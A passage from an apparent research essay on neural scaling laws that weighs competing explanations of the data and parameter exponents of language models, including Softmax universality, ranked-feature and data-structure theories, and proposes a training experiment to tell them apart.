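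| Farseer | 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.231 |

The published data exponent lies between the two predictions, slightly nearer to the one from ranked features. The refit with 240 runs instead favours universality, which predicts 1/3. The refitted exponent has a standard error of 0.02, which puts it about five standard errors above the ranked-feature prediction and less than two above 1/3. With all 245 runs, it is more than two standard errors above 1/3 and even further above the ranked-feature prediction. Farseer also favours universality.

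I think the refitted exponents count against the simplest ranked-feature model, because the published value came from a fitting program that stopped too early. They don't establish universality, because other explanations fit them too. A ranked-feature model in which rarer features take more parameters can match both exponents. The smooth-surface theory also predicts equal exponents, and gives 1/3 for both if the data have 12 dimensions. An exact fit to a power-law spectrum gives the same values if a = 1/3. All of these agree with the refit on one collection of text, but they predict different results for another.

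There may not be a single data exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model size in the Chinchilla data, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The training recipe may also matter. On FineWeb-Edu, their two-layer transformers had exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data with standard settings, compared with 0.50 for parameters and 0.41 for data with muP. The batch size and context length also differed between those runs, so muP may not be the cause. Still, both sets of runs used transformers and the same text, and neither gave an exponent of one third for both parameters and data.

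The experiments that simplified natural text change the data more directly, and the parameter exponent moved from 0.98 to 0.50. Liu and Gore could reply that text made from word pairs is outside their universality class. Its entropy of 5.40 nats equals a choice among about 220 equally likely tokens, so predictions of the next token are far from confident. This reply could protect universality from contrary results, just as positing an undiscovered bottleneck protects the bottleneck account. It is easier to test, though, because entropy, the density of near-ties and the overlap between features can all be measured before anyone fits an exponent.

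### Early and late training

Cagnetta's group used the formula γ/(2β) to predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of text, and measured values close to them. Liu and Gore propose that each theory is right about a different stage of training. Early on, the model's predictions are fairly even and Softmax behaves almost linearly, so the structure of the data sets the exponent. Later, the predictions become confident and the exponent follows the one-third law.

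Part of this disagreement may be only apparent. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore point out that Cagnetta's group left out the irreducible loss, and that a raw slope of 0.19 over a limited range is compatible with a true exponent of 1/3.

If the two exponents differ, the proposed order of the stages is a problem. When two sources of error add up, the one that falls more slowly makes up a growing share of the total. Suppose each initially contributes 0.5 to the loss, one with an exponent of 0.17 and the other with 1/3. After a 1,000-fold increase in data, the first still contributes about 0.15 and the second 0.05. The error from the structure of the text should therefore dominate late in training, and the error from Softmax earlier. For the proposed order to work, confident predictions must somehow speed up the learning of rare or distant structure, so that the slower term disappears.

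The toy experiments give some support for that, since the loss approached the one-third law even when the inputs had a power-law spectrum. But the main toy network had only 32 input directions, so the tail of its spectrum was too short to slow training for long. Natural text may have a much longer tail of structure to learn.

The two theories also concern different resources. The one-third law describes training time, and it applies to data only because large models usually see each token once. Cagnetta's group let their models pass over each sample several times and chose the best number of passes, so their exponents describe how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text. Both laws could hold at once, and researchers can't distinguish them using ordinary training runs.

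Liu and Gore accept that their account implies pre-training may be limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of unique text. To test this, a researcher could train the same model on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens and compare the loss on new text after equal numbers of steps. If Softmax limits how fast the loss falls, the three loss curves should match until the smaller collections begin to cause overfitting. If the limit is instead the amount of unique text, the model trained on the smallest collection should run out of new structure to learn, and its loss should become higher than the others', however gradually its logits grow.
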